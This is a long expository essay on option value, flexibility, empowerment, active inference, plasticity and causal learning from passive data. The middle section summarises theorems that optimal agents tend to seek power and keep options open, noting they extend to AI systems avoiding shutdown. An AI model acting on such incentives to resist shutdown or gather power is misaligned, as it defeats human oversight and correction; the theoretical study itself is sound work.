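Fisher and Hanemann define option value as the gain from being able to learn, given that the decision-maker waits. Here it is 5 − 1 = 4. In general, write $\theta$ for the unknown facts, $B(1,\theta)$ for the later benefit if the land is developed by then, and $B(0,\theta)$ for the later benefit if it is not. The option value is

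$$OV = E\big[\max\{B(0,\theta),\, B(1,\theta)\}\big] - \max\big\{E[B(0,\theta)],\; E[B(1,\theta)]\big\}$$

This can't be negative, by the same argument as in Good's theorem. So the prospect of news can change the best decision from developing now to waiting, but never the reverse.

They also estimate an option value in money, using a partly hypothetical example. Researchers had found a perennial wild relative of corn in a remote part of Mexico. The benefits of preserving its habitat would come from using the plant to breed a cheaper crop, which might never work. In the example, the expected future benefits are about $3.1 billion for development and about $0.8 billion for preservation. The option value is still $328 million, so the planner should develop now only if the immediate benefits of development exceed those of preservation by more than that amount. A planner who ignored the chance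 of learning more would develop if the immediate benefits of development were larger by any amount.

The argument assumes that the information will arrive whether or not anyone develops the land. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, accept that the conclusion changes if development is the only way to learn, because this strengthens the case for some development now. For example, an oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough oil to be worth extracting. They think such cases are less common in conservation, where the uncertainty is usually about the benefits of preservation and biologists can study a plant without clearing its habitat.

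When the decision is how much to commit, expecting to learn more does not always favour committing less. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) discusses a firm that buys machines before it knows the price of its product and hires workers afterwards. Expecting to learn the price may lead the firm to buy fewer machines or more, depending partly on how easily workers can replace machines. A firm with more machines can expand further if the price turns out to be high, so buying fewer is not obviously the flexible choice. Several economists had concluded from such cases that the prospect of learning often does not favour flexibility. Narain and colleagues reply that those economists mistook some sufficient conditions for necessary ones, and that the two real exceptions are probably unimportant in practice.

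### How information and flexibility depend on each other

Jones and Ostroy (1984), in *Flexibility and Uncertainty*, give the link between information and flexibility a general form, relating the value of flexibility to how much information an agent expects to receive. They apply it to holding money, since cash keeps more purchases open than a house does, as well as to delaying investments. The council's decision shows how this works if the climate study is right only some of the time:

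| Accuracy of the study | Value of waiting | Option value | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 80% | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 100% | 5 | 4 | 3 |

At 60% accuracy, the study's result would not change the council's decision, so keeping the option open has no value. The option value rises with accuracy, and above 70% it is high enough to make waiting the better choice.

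The value of information in the last column compares the council's best choice with news to its best choice without news. With a perfect study, the best choice is to wait, which is worth 5. Without news, it is to flood now, which is worth 2, so the value of information is 3. The option value is higher, at 4, because it compares waiting with news to waiting without news, even though a council that expected no news would not wait.

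Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, describes option value as "distinct from but bounded by" the value of information. Fisher and Hanemann show that this is a lower bound, as Fisher and Krutilla (1983) also found in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, so option value is at least as large as the value of information. If the council would flood the valley now even with news on the way, the value of information is zero and option value is at least zero. If the council would wait for the news, both measures start from the value of waiting with news. The value of information subtracts the value of the best choice without news, while option value subtracts the value of waiting without news, which can't be higher. Hanemann adds that some of his conclusions need modifying when the council can flood part of the valley.

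In turn, information is worth less to an agent with fewer options. *The Value of Information Given Decision Flexibility* gives an upper limit on the value of information at any level of flexibility, which is the value of perfect information with full flexibility. The perfect climate study is worth 4 to a council that has waited, and nothing to one that has already flooded the valley. Seeking information and keeping options open are separate capacities, but each is often worth much more to an agent that has both.

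### Why most goals favour having more options

The council keeps its option open because it is uncertain. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) reach a similar conclusion about agents that know exactly what they want and how their environment works. They model the environment as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, actions that move the agent between them, and a reward for each state. They ask which actions are optimal for most of the reward functions an agent could have.

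Suppose an agent can go left to end state A, or right to a junction where it can choose between end states B and C. The agent stays in its end state forever, and the optimal choice is the one that gives the highest average reward in the long run. If we draw the reward for each end state independently from the same continuous distribution, A, B and C are equally likely to have the highest reward. Going left is optimal only if A has the highest reward, so going right is optimal two-thirds of the time.

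Turner and colleagues' main results don't require the rewards to be independent. Any three rewards, such as 9, 5 and 1, can be assigned to A, B and C in six ways. In four of them the 9 goes to B or C, so going right is better. More generally, whenever going left is strictly better, swapping the rewards of A and B makes going right strictly better, so assignments that favour left can't outnumber those that favour right. The theorems concern "most" reward functions in the sense that, of all the ways to rearrange a given set of rewards among the states, at least as many favour the action with more options as favour the other.

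The theorems apply to optimal policies in environments with finitely many states, where the agent can see which state it is in. One theorem holds no matter how much the agent discounts later rewards. It requires the possible futures after one action to contain a copy of those after the other, meaning that swapping some states turns the second set into part of the first. Its conclusion about optimal actions also requires that the agent can reach the states in those futures only by immediately taking one of the two actions or an equivalent one. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions are hard to satisfy.

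A second theorem compares only where the agent can end up in the long run. It covers more environments, but it applies only to agents that maximise average reward. The larger set of long-run outcomes must contain a copy of the smaller set, and neither may share states with the remaining outcomes that could be best for some reward function. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, dying immediately leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of long-run outcomes available. For most reward functions, such an agent will therefore avoid dying immediately, even if its rewards are unrelated to the game's usual score. Turner and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI systems that people might want to shut down.

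They also define the power of a state as roughly the average reward an optimal agent could get from there across many possible reward functions. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, end state A has a power of 1/2. The junction has a power of 2/3, which is the average of the higher of two random draws. This equals the probability that going right is optimal only by coincidence.

An action that leads to more power isn't always more likely to be optimal. In one example, one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. Every long-run outcome that matters after the second action is also available after the first. Yet the first is optimal for only a third of reward functions, because it is a detour for most goals. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) repeats this example to reject the idea that optimal policies seek power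 by definition.

### What the theorems leave open

Turner and colleagues point out that real agents often can't see the whole state of their environment and that learned policies are rarely optimal. They also note that AI designers try to choose good reward functions, so counting every rearrangement equally may be misleading. If designers nearly always chose rewards that made A best, an agent at the fork would nearly always go left.

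Another objection is that the tendency to go right depends on treating B and C as different outcomes while treating two ways of reaching A as the same. Suppose the agent has two buttons at every step, and after it goes left, both lead to A. If rewards depend only on the end state, it doesn't matter which button the agent presses there. But if we also draw independent rewards for which button it presses, the left path has two outcomes, just like the right path, and each path is optimal half the time. Ignoring the buttons is an assumption about goals, though often a reasonable one, since few goals are about which button to press.

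Agents with limited abilities may also benefit from a state that offers fewer possible outcomes. Turner and colleagues imagine a state where half of the agent's actions lead to one end state and half lead to another. In a second state, the agent has an astronomical number of actions. Two of them lead to two different end states, and all the rest lead to a third. An optimal agent could reach three end states from the second state and only two from the first. But an agent that learns by trying actions at random would almost certainly find only one of the three, so it would have more options in practice in the first state.

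Even where the theorems apply, they don't show that an optimal agent values having options. An agent that goes right because B is best would do so even if C did not exist. The tendency to go right appears across many agents with different goals, because more of those goals are reached through the junction. The uncertainty in this argument is an observer's uncertainty about the agent's goal. An agent that knows its goal is A should give up B and C immediately.

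### When fewer options are better

Someone could still hold that open options are good in themselves. The economist Amartya Sen's comparison of fasting with starving supports this view for people. Neither person eats, but the one who is fasting could, and many people think this freedom matters. An agent that valued options in this way would have a reason to preserve ones it never expected to use. But this is a claim about what is worth wanting, and an intelligent agent might not want open options for their own sake. For an agent that wants something else, an extra option can be worthless, use up resources or do harm.

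The sandwich option is worthless to someone who already has soup and salad. A council that expects no news gains nothing by waiting, because it pays 1 to make the same decision next year. An agent that has to examine every option before choosing may also spend more on examining them than the best one is worth.

Options can be harmful to someone who expects to be tempted. *Preference for Flexibility and Dynamic Consistency* belongs to a line of research on preferences over menus, much of which studies variations on a model of self-control by the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer. In their model, each item $x$ has a value $u(x)$ by the person's considered standards and a tempting pull $v(x)$. The value of a menu is

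$$W(M) = \max_{x \in M}\,[u(x) + v(x)] \;-\; \max_{y \in M} v(y)$$

Suppose salad has a value of 5 and a temptation of 0, while cake has a value of 1 and a temptation of 3. A menu with only salad is worth 5. If the menu also includes cake, the person still chooses salad, since 5 + 0 is more than 1 + 3, but resisting the cake subtracts 3, so the larger menu is worth only 2. A person who knows this will keep cake out of the house. Dekel and colleagues extend Kreps's approach to people like this, who want flexibility in some circumstances and commitment in others.

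An option can also do harm by changing how other people behave. *Ex Ante Incentives and Ex Post Flexibility* examines this problem in organisations. If employees expect a firm to abandon projects whenever conditions change, they may put less effort into them at the start. The firm may then do better with procedures that make changing course harder, even though it will sometimes have to continue a bad project.

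With an opponent, the effect can be stronger. Suppose an army holds an island and has a bridge behind it. If the enemy attacks, the army will lose 5 by fighting or 2 by retreating. The enemy wants to attack only if the army will retreat. While the bridge stands, the enemy can predict a retreat, so it attacks and the army loses 2. If the army burns the bridge in full view of the enemy, the army will have to fight if attacked, so the enemy stays away and the army loses nothing.

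These cases don't contradict Kreps's formula, which assumes that a larger menu changes nothing except what the person can choose. Good's theorem makes similar assumptions about evidence. Someone who hides the cake is like Ann, who avoids seeing a coin toss because she doesn't trust herself to respond to it well. The army is like someone whose payoffs would change if they looked.

A defender of keeping options open could point out that burning the bridge was an option too, and that the army was better off for having it. But this weakens the advice to keep options open, since the army benefits from this option only by using it to destroy another. The more defensible claim is that an agent should be able to preserve useful options and give up the rest.

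### Part of intelligence or a by-product

In 1985 Fisher and Hanemann described option value as a tax on commitment that can correct the decisions of someone who forgets that they will learn more later. Suppose the council forgets that it will learn the results of the perfect climate study. It thinks waiting is worth 1 and flooding now is worth 2, so it floods the valley. If we tax flooding by the option value of 4, flooding now is worth −2 and the council correctly waits.

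A council that plans to use the study doesn't need the tax, because it already knows that waiting is worth 5. The tax could also make its decisions worse. If waiting for the news cost 5 instead of 1, waiting would be worth only 1, and the council should flood now, which is worth 2. The tax would make flooding appear to be worth −2, so the council would wrongly wait. Fisher and Hanemann agree with their opponent, the economist A. Myrick Freeman, that option value is a result of a proper analysis and not something to estimate separately and add to it.

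A built-in drive to keep options open would work like this tax. It could help an agent that can't foresee what it will learn or can't work out what its options will be worth. An agent that can do both already keeps options open as a by-product of pursuing its goals under uncertainty, so an additional drive would lead it to give up too much to preserve them.

An agent that could not wait would get 2 instead of 5 in the original case, and it would suffer similar losses wherever useful information arrives before it has to make an irreversible choice. If general intelligence means doing well across many environments, a serious inability to wait counts against an agent having it. An inability to commit does too, since an agent that always kept its options open would lose out by waiting even when it had nothing left to learn.

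## Measuring control over the future and expected information

In the cases so far, agents gathered evidence or kept options open because doing so served some other goal. Researchers have also built these behaviours into agents directly. Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can affect what it later observes, and some researchers have agents maximise it instead of pursuing a goal. In active inference, a framework from theoretical neurobiology, an agent rates each action partly by how much it expects to learn from taking it.

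### Empowerment

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car, which has more empowerment with a full tank than with an empty one because it can bring about more outcomes.

Klyubin and his co-authors treated actions as messages that an agent sends to its own later senses. Empowerment is the most information, in bits, that those messages can carry:

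$$\mathfrak{E}_n = \max_{p(a_{1:n})} I(A_{1:n};\, O_n)$$

Here $A_{1:n}$ is a sequence of $n$ actions and $O_n$ is the observation that follows the last one. The mutual information $I$ is the average number of bits by which knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the observation. The maximum is over all probability distributions from which the agent could draw its actions, and information theorists call it the channel capacity.

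For a single action, the mutual information is

$$I(A;O) = H(O) - H(O \mid A)$$

where $H(O)$ is the uncertainty about the observation for someone who doesn't know the action, and $H(O \mid A)$ is the uncertainty left once they do. If every action has a certain result, nothing is left, and the mutual information is just $H(O)$. This is largest when all the possible observations are equally likely, and it then equals the logarithm, to base 2, of their number.

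Suppose an agent has four buttons that turn a lamp red, green, blue and white. Its empowerment is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. If the white button is rewired to give red, only three colours remain and empowerment falls to $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits. Adding more red buttons would not raise it. When results are certain, empowerment therefore depends on the number of distinguishable outcomes rather than the number of actions, and doubling the number of outcomes adds one bit.

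Noise reduces the total. Suppose there are two buttons, for red and green, but the lamp shows the wrong colour 10% of the time. If the agent presses each button half the time, both colours are equally likely, so $H(O)$ is 1 bit. Someone who knows which button it pressed is still uncertain by

$$0.1 \log_2 \tfrac{1}{0.1} + 0.9 \log_2 \tfrac{1}{0.9} \approx 0.47$$

bits, which leaves an empowerment of about 0.53 bits. If the lamp were wrong half the time, the buttons would make no difference and empowerment would be zero.

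Empowerment measures what an agent could do, regardless of what it actually does, because the formula takes a maximum. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, call this potential empowerment and contrast it with actual empowerment, which takes the agent's preferences into account. A footballer with the ball can send it in many directions, but if she is in front of an open goal and wants to score, only one direction fits her preference.

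We calculate objective empowerment from the true effects of an agent's actions, and subjective empowerment from the agent's beliefs about those effects. Suppose a switch turns a lamp on in one position and off in the other, but the agent doesn't know which is which. Its objective empowerment is 1 bit, but its subjective empowerment is zero because it believes either position is equally likely to turn the lamp on. Trying the switch once raises its subjective empowerment to 1 bit.

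### Expected free energy

The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his co-authors developed active inference. An active inference agent has a model of how hidden states of the world produce observations. It also expresses its preferences as probabilities, giving a high probability to the observations it wants. It then chooses the action with the lowest expected free energy. If the only thing the agent doesn't know is the hidden state $s$, the expected free energy of an action $a$ is

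$$G(a) = -\underbrace{E\big[D_{KL}\big(Q(s \mid o,a)\,\|\,Q(s \mid a)\big)\big]}_{\text{epistemic value}} \;-\; \underbrace{E\big[\ln P(o)\big]}_{\text{preference satisfaction}}$$

Here $o$ is the observation that follows the action, $Q$ stands for the agent's beliefs, and $P(o)$ is the probability that expresses how much the agent wants $o$. The divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how much the observation would change the agent's beliefs. Its average over possible observations is the action's epistemic value, which is the reduction in uncertainty that the agent expects. Both terms have a minus sign, so the agent favours informative actions and actions that lead to what it wants. If it plans several steps ahead, it chooses the sequence of actions with roughly the lowest total (*Addressing the Subsumption Thesis*, 2025).

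Epistemic value differs from the value of information in decision theory. We can compare them using the earlier choice between act A, which is worth 10 if a statement S is true and nothing otherwise, and act B, which is worth 6 either way:

| Accuracy of the test of S | Epistemic value (bits) | Value of information |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.007 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.03 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 1 |
| 100% | 1 | 2 |

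The two least accurate tests are useless for the choice but still have some epistemic value.

*Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents* (Dutta, Ramachandran and Sra, 2026) identifies a case in which the value of information equals the expected information gain. The paper studies AI assistants that can either act on a request or first ask the user a question, with some penalty for asking. The two measures are equal when the final decision is to state a probability for each possibility and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the truth. The epistemic term is therefore the value of information to an agent whose only task is to make accurate forecasts. The same information may be worth more, less or nothing to an agent with a different task.

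### A maze with a cue

Wilson and colleagues apply both measures to a simplified T-maze. Cheese is in the left or right arm with equal probability, and an electric shock is in the other. The agent has two moves and can choose Left, Right or Cue each time. The cue shows which arm has the cheese. The arms are traps, because once the agent enters one, every later action brings the same cheese or shock.

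| Situation | What the actions lead to | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | Left and Right: cheese or shock, with even odds. Cue: one of two readings, with even odds | $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit |
| In an arm | The same observation, whatever the agent does | $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits |
| After the cue | One arm: cheese. The other: shock. Cue: the same reading again | $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits |

The agent has three actions at the start, but Left and Right lead to the same mixture of observations, so it has only two distinguishable choices. The cue replaces even odds about the cheese with certainty, providing 1 bit of information. It doesn't give the agent any new moves, but it makes cheese an effective option because the agent can now get it whenever it chooses.

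Wilson and colleagues suggest that exploring increases empowerment in general, but they demonstrate this only in the maze. Information that changes only the agent's beliefs cannot lower its subjective empowerment on average. For any fixed way of choosing actions, mutual information is a convex function of the agent's beliefs about what its actions do, so its average after learning is at least as high as its value before. The agent can also pick the best way of choosing actions after it learns, which cannot reduce that average. Good's theorem has a similar proof. A particular discovery can still lower subjective empowerment, as when a pilot finds that the rudder has jammed.

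Conversely, the maze shows that an agent needs some empowerment to get information by acting. In an arm, every action brings the same observation, so no action can reveal anything. An agent with no empowerment can't choose to see something more informative, but it could still learn by watching, like a prisoner who can see the street from a window but can't affect it.

These figures depend on how Wilson and colleagues describe the maze. In their model, the arms have an epistemic value of zero because both are assigned a single hidden state in which cheese or shock comes up at random. But an agent that goes left and gets a shock could infer that the cheese was on the right. If the hidden state is instead the location of the cheese, all three actions have an epistemic value of 1 bit. The bit from an arm comes too late to be useful, but epistemic value doesn't depend on usefulness. Under this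 description, only the agent's preferences could lead it to the cue.

The empowerment figures also depend on what counts as an observation. Wilson and colleagues note that a standard software version of the maze also reports the agent's position, giving 24 possible combinations of readings. Each action then leads to a different set of observations, so empowerment is at its maximum from the start. They suggest counting only the kinds of observation the agent has preferences about. If we count only cheese, shock and neither, empowerment is again 1 bit at the start and 1.58 bits after the cue.

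They treat these figures as grades of agency, from zero to high. But the same agent can go from 1 bit to 1.58 bits and then to zero in two moves, so the figures measure its situation at least as much as the agent itself.

### Whether this differs from maximising reward

Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference and artificial reasoning*, claim that information-seeking actions "cannot be cast as optimising a (value) function of states *per se*". Suppose two agents are in the same position in identical mazes, and only one has seen the cue. Visiting the cue is useful only to the agent that hasn't seen it, although the world outside both agents is in the same state. If we assigned a value to each state of the world and ignored the agents' beliefs, we would have to recommend the same action to both.

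The claim is correct, but Bayesian decision theory doesn't ignore beliefs. In the small bandit, $V_n(p)$ was the value of having $n$ rounds left and giving S a probability of $p$, so it was the value of a belief. Planners commonly use such values in problems with hidden states, called partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs). Friston and colleagues' argument therefore applies to methods that value only states of the world, not to planning over beliefs.

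They add that "one cannot learn to be curious", because the best response to an observation changes as the agent learns. This rules out a fixed mapping from the latest observation to an action. But an agent could learn a policy that uses the whole history of actions and observations, such as "visit the cue unless you have already seen it".

Wilson and colleagues limit their T-maze agent to planning one step ahead so that it "cannot simply look two steps ahead" to see why the cue is useful. Suppose reading the cue is worth 0, cheese is worth $c$ and a shock is worth $s$. Entering an arm at random is worth $c + s$ on average, because the agent gets the same result on both steps. Visiting the cue first and then taking the cheese is worth $c$. A reward maximiser that plans both steps will therefore visit the cue whenever $s < 0$, without any bonus for information.

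The table compares three agents, using Wilson and colleagues' description of the maze. $G$ uses natural logarithms, so the 1 bit from the cue counts as 0.69.

| Agent | Cheese 2, shock −1 | Cheese 3, shock −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises reward, one step ahead | Arm (0.5 against 0) | Arm (1 against 0) |
| Minimises expected free energy, one step ahead | Cue (0.69 against 0.5) | Arm (1 against 0.69) |
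| Maximises reward, two steps ahead | Cue (2 against 1) | Cue (3 against 2) |

In the first column, the epistemic term makes up for the agent's failure to look ahead. In the second, the cheese is attractive enough to outweigh that term, so the agent gambles on an arm even though going to the cue would serve it better.

*Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian* (2026) reports the same problem in a larger maze. One of two goal cells contains a reward, and a cue at the end of a dead-end corridor shows which. The agent has up to 25 steps and plans six ahead. The standard active inference agent never visits the cue because it gives more weight to reaching the goal sooner than to the information. An alternative agent increases the weight on information until it expects its plan to yield at least a set amount. It visits the cue and then goes to the goal with the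 reward. A preference for information must therefore have a suitable weight to make an agent seek the information it needs.

How an agent plans also affects how much reward it gets. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (2024) defines expected free energy for a sequence of actions fixed in advance. With cheese worth 3 and a shock worth −1, the sequence "Cue, Right" has an average reward of 1, and "Right, Right" has an average of 2. The best plan is to visit the cue and then go where it points, which is worth 3, but this is not a fixed sequence because the second action depends on the cue. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) finds that standard active inference maximises reward one step ahead but not further, while a recursive version maximises it over any finite number of steps. These results assume exact inference, known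 effects of actions and preferences strong enough to dominate the information term.

Someone who wants a reward-maximising agent to be curious can also add information to the reward. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (2026) does this with a reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$:

$$U(s,a) = I(\theta;\, S' \mid s,a,D) \;-\; \lambda\, E_\theta\big[H(S' \mid s,a,\theta)\big]$$

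The first term measures how much the next state $S'$ is expected to reveal about $\theta$, the unknown facts about how the environment works. The second penalises randomness that learning can't remove. Because the reward depends on $D$, the data collected so far, the information term disappears once there is nothing left to learn. Friston and colleagues are therefore right that such a reward can't depend on the state alone, but a designer can easily make it depend on the data too.

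Dutta and colleagues conclude that sharply separating active inference from reinforcement learning, which trains agents to maximise reward, "would be misleading". Reinforcement learning can include information bonuses, and active inference can use reinforcement learning methods. They think active inference is useful mainly because its objective includes information from the start, whereas designers of reinforcement learning systems usually have to add it.

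Friston and colleagues' simulations show that the information terms can help. Their agent sees three coloured balls, one at a time, and has to choose a colour. If the centre ball is green, the correct answer is green. If it is red, the answer is the colour of the left ball, and if it is blue, the colour of the right ball. The agent starts with 81 possible rules, including the true one. With all the information terms in place, it took 19.4 trials on average to find the rule and scored 150 points. When it valued information about the balls but not about the rule, it took 28.5 trials and scored 89.2. With no information terms, it failed to find the rule within 64 trials in about half of the games and scored 51.

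But this last agent behaved randomly, because it had no preference between right and wrong answers until it had found the rule. The simulations therefore don't compare active inference with an agent that prefers right answers and plans how to get them.

One of the simulations does show that the epistemic term is a drive to get information, whether or not the agent can use it. In a run where the agent already knew the rule, it looked at the centre ball and then the left one, and chose the correct colour. It then looked at the right ball, which had no bearing on the answer. A reward maximiser would have been indifferent to looking at the right ball, since looking carried no penalty.

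### Plasticity and agency

Abel and colleagues pair empowerment with plasticity, which measures how much an agent's observations influence its actions. They define both using directed information, a form of mutual information that counts only the influence of earlier events on later ones. In the T-maze, an agent that always goes left has no plasticity, while an agent that follows the cue has 1 bit between its first observation and its second action, because the cue determines which arm it enters.

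"Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment" proves that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and that the agent's empowerment equals its environment's plasticity. In the paper's framework, an agent is a rule that produces an action from the history so far, and an environment is a rule that produces an observation from that history. Swapping the names "action" and "observation" therefore turns each into the other. For example, when Alice and Bob play poker, each one's actions are what the other observes, so Bob's influence on Alice is both his empowerment and her plasticity.

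The equality follows almost directly from the definitions, but Abel and colleagues use it to prove a less obvious result. Over the same period, the sum of an agent's plasticity and empowerment cannot exceed a limit set by the length of the period and the number of possible actions and observations. If either reaches the limit, the other is zero. They illustrate this with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the room at one end, the lever does nothing and the light changes at random, so the mouse can receive new information but has no control. In the room at the other end, the mouse controls the light completely and learns nothing from it.

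This limit is consistent with the T-maze, where information increased empowerment. The limit applies only within the same period, and the agent in the maze learned from the cue on its first move and used what it had learned on its second. Abel and colleagues suggest that agents may alternate between phases of high plasticity and high empowerment. The limit also concerns the influence a particular agent actually has. It doesn't restrict potential empowerment, so it doesn't show that an agent has to give up options to learn.

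Abel and colleagues tentatively propose that a system is an agent if and only if it has some plasticity and some empowerment. A recorded announcement would not be an agent, since nothing it receives changes what it plays. A weather forecasting program whose forecasts never affected its later data would not be one either. A thermostat would qualify, because it responds to the temperature and also changes it. A system can therefore meet the definition without ever seeking information or protecting its options, and the definition doesn't settle whether a system that fails it could be intelligent.

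Abel and colleagues acknowledge that the measure of plasticity assigns zero to every agent in an environment without randomness, even an agent that is learning its way around. They explain that the environment could not have behaved differently, so the agent had nothing to respond to. They suggest that a version based on the agent's beliefs or memory could avoid this result.

In *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, Lucas and Precup (2026) worked out how to maximise plasticity over many steps and tested the results. Their simplest environment has two states and two actions, and the agent's actions affect what happens next in only one of the states. The agent ended up with about 0.92 bits of plasticity and no empowerment. It still had choices, but its action followed so predictably from its state that knowing the action added no information about what would happen next. In a second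 environment, the agent could cross one bridge to a room where it could move freely, or another to a room where every action sent it to a random place. It chose the random room, which gave it more to react to.

Lucas and Precup left out all other rewards to isolate the effect of plasticity, and they hope to combine it with empowerment and reward in later work. Their results are evidence against using plasticity alone as a drive, but they don't show that agents should have less plasticity.

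### Limits of the measures

Empowerment depends on how many steps ahead we measure it and on whether the agent can respond to what it sees along the way. A trap that takes ten steps to close has no effect on empowerment measured five steps ahead. At the start of the T-maze, the 2005 definition gives 1 bit for two steps as well as for one, because the agent must fix both actions in advance and only the final observation counts. Philippe Capdepuy's later version, which Abel and colleagues build on, lets the agent respond to what it sees and counts the observations at both steps. This gives 2 bits, because the agent has four distinguishable courses. It can go straight to an arm, or it can visit the cue and then choose cheese, a shock or the cue again.

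Long horizons also require a lot of computation. An agent with four actions has more than a million possible sequences of ten steps, and the definition requires finding the best probability distribution over all of them. Researchers have developed neural network approximations, and Lucas and Precup describe methods that break the calculation into single steps. Plasticity is difficult to maximise for a similar reason. Lucas and Precup's agent must choose its responses to all the possible next states together, so with four actions and ten possible next states, there are 1,048,576 combinations at each point. They use a shortcut to avoid checking them all.

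A more basic problem is that empowerment ignores whether outcomes matter. A choice between two equally painful shocks counts as 1 bit, the same as a choice between cheese and a shock. In the lunch example, a menu of soup and salad gives 1 bit, and adding a sandwich you would never choose raises this to 1.58 bits. By contrast, an outcome adds to Turner and colleagues' measure of power only if it would be the best one available for some possible goal.

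Wilson and colleagues suggest counting only the observations an agent cares about. This would exclude irrelevant ones, such as the colour of the maze's walls, but cheese and shocks would still count equally. Suppose the maze allowed many moves instead of two, and an agent tried only to maximise its empowerment one step ahead. It would visit the cue, which raises its empowerment to 1.58 bits, and stay there because entering either arm would reduce its empowerment to zero. It would therefore never eat the cheese.

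## Whether learning from given data can be enough

The agent in the T-maze can look at the cue before it picks an arm. A passive learner can't seek out information this way, because its data don't depend on its actions. Thomas thinks many AI researchers expect larger datasets and models to make up for this. He argues that no amount of scale can replace intervention, which means setting some part of the world to a chosen value and seeing what follows.

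### The hypothesis that models converge

Thomas directs his argument at *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that vision and language models are converging on one statistical model of the reality behind their data. A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, its representation, and we can measure which inputs it treats as similar. Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that could solve more tasks agreed more about which images were alike. Language models that were better at predicting text also agreed more with vision models.

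Their main reason is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so every added task rules some out. With enough data, which they imagine as the whole internet and "all offline scientific measurements", very few solutions would be left. They conclude that scale is enough to reach this point, though some methods will get there more efficiently.

The evidence for convergence is mixed. Agreement between language and vision models reached only 0.16 on a scale with a maximum of 1. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that larger networks can look more alike by chance. They estimated this effect by shuffling the data so that one network's representation of an item was paired with another's representation of a different item. After they corrected for the effect, most of the convergence in overall structure disappeared, but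 networks still matched in which items were close neighbours.

Thomas's objection would apply even if the convergence were complete.

### Two worlds with the same records

Suppose a log records every minute whether a pump is running ($X = 1$) and whether a lamp is lit ($Y = 1$). Each is on half the time, and they agree in 90% of entries:

| | Lamp off | Lamp on |
|---|---|---|
| Pump off | 45% | 5% |
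| Pump on | 5% | 45% |

This table would be exactly the same whether the pump controls the lamp or the lamp controls the pump, with a fault 10% of the time in either case.

Now someone switches the pump on by hand. Write $do(X=1)$ for this, to distinguish it from finding the pump already on. Then

$$P(Y=1 \mid do(X=1)) = \begin{cases} 0.9 & \text{if } X \text{ causes } Y \\ 0.5 & \text{if } Y \text{ causes } X \end{cases}$$

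In the second world, switching the pump on does not affect the lamp, which is still lit half the time. The answer is also 0.5 if a hidden timer controls both the pump and the lamp.

A method that uses only the table must give the same answer in both worlds, so it will be wrong in at least one of them, even with a longer log or a larger network.

A Bayesian agent has the same problem. Suppose it gives each of the two worlds a probability of 0.5. Every entry in the log is equally likely in both, so after a million entries the probabilities are still 0.5. The agent expects the lamp to light with probability 0.7 if it switches the pump on, which is wrong in both worlds. But if it switches the pump on ten times and the lamp lights nine times, the odds that the pump controls the lamp become about 40 to 1.

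Thomas also proves that a Bayesian model that describes only observations can't be used to predict what an intervention would do unless someone adds rules for interventions. The agent in this example already has such rules, because each of its hypotheses includes a prediction of what will happen if someone switches the pump on. It can therefore learn from the experiment by ordinary conditionalisation.

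The problem extends beyond two variables. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) shows that, without further assumptions, observations never determine the effects of every possible intervention. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) gives a family of models in which a fixed-length description is enough to answer every question about observations, but the description needed to answer questions about interventions grows with the square of the model's size. Observations may still be enough to answer some questions about interventions, and *The Causal Description Gap* concludes only that training a system to predict observations "need not" teach it the effects of interventions.

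### How much this counts against convergence

Thomas considers two readings of the hypothesis. On the strict reading, the shared representation contains everything needed to predict the effects of actions, and the pump and lamp example shows that this is false. On the relaxed reading, some other part of the network supplies the causal assumptions. Thomas replies that if that part and the representation were trained together, the representation would probably distinguish worlds that produce the same observations, and networks might then no longer share a single representation.

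*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests a more modest reading, in which models converge on the statistics of whatever generates their observations. The example doesn't refute this, because the two worlds have the same statistics. But on this reading, convergence doesn't show that a model can predict what its actions would do.

The mathematical version of the hypothesis fits the modest reading best. In it, models converge on a measure of how often two observations occur close together in time, regardless of which comes first. Huh and colleagues present this measure as only one candidate for what models converge on. Their proof also assumes that observations lose no information about the underlying events. Observations that complete would reveal a hidden timer, but they wouldn't show whether the pump controls the lamp or the reverse, since the log already records both perfectly.

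### When observation is enough

A passive learner can sometimes work out what causes what if it makes further assumptions. Suppose the log also records a heater whose state is unrelated to the pump's but correlated with the lamp's. Then the lamp can't control the pump, because if it did, the heater would be correlated with the pump too. This reasoning assumes faithfulness, which means that causal influences don't cancel out exactly.

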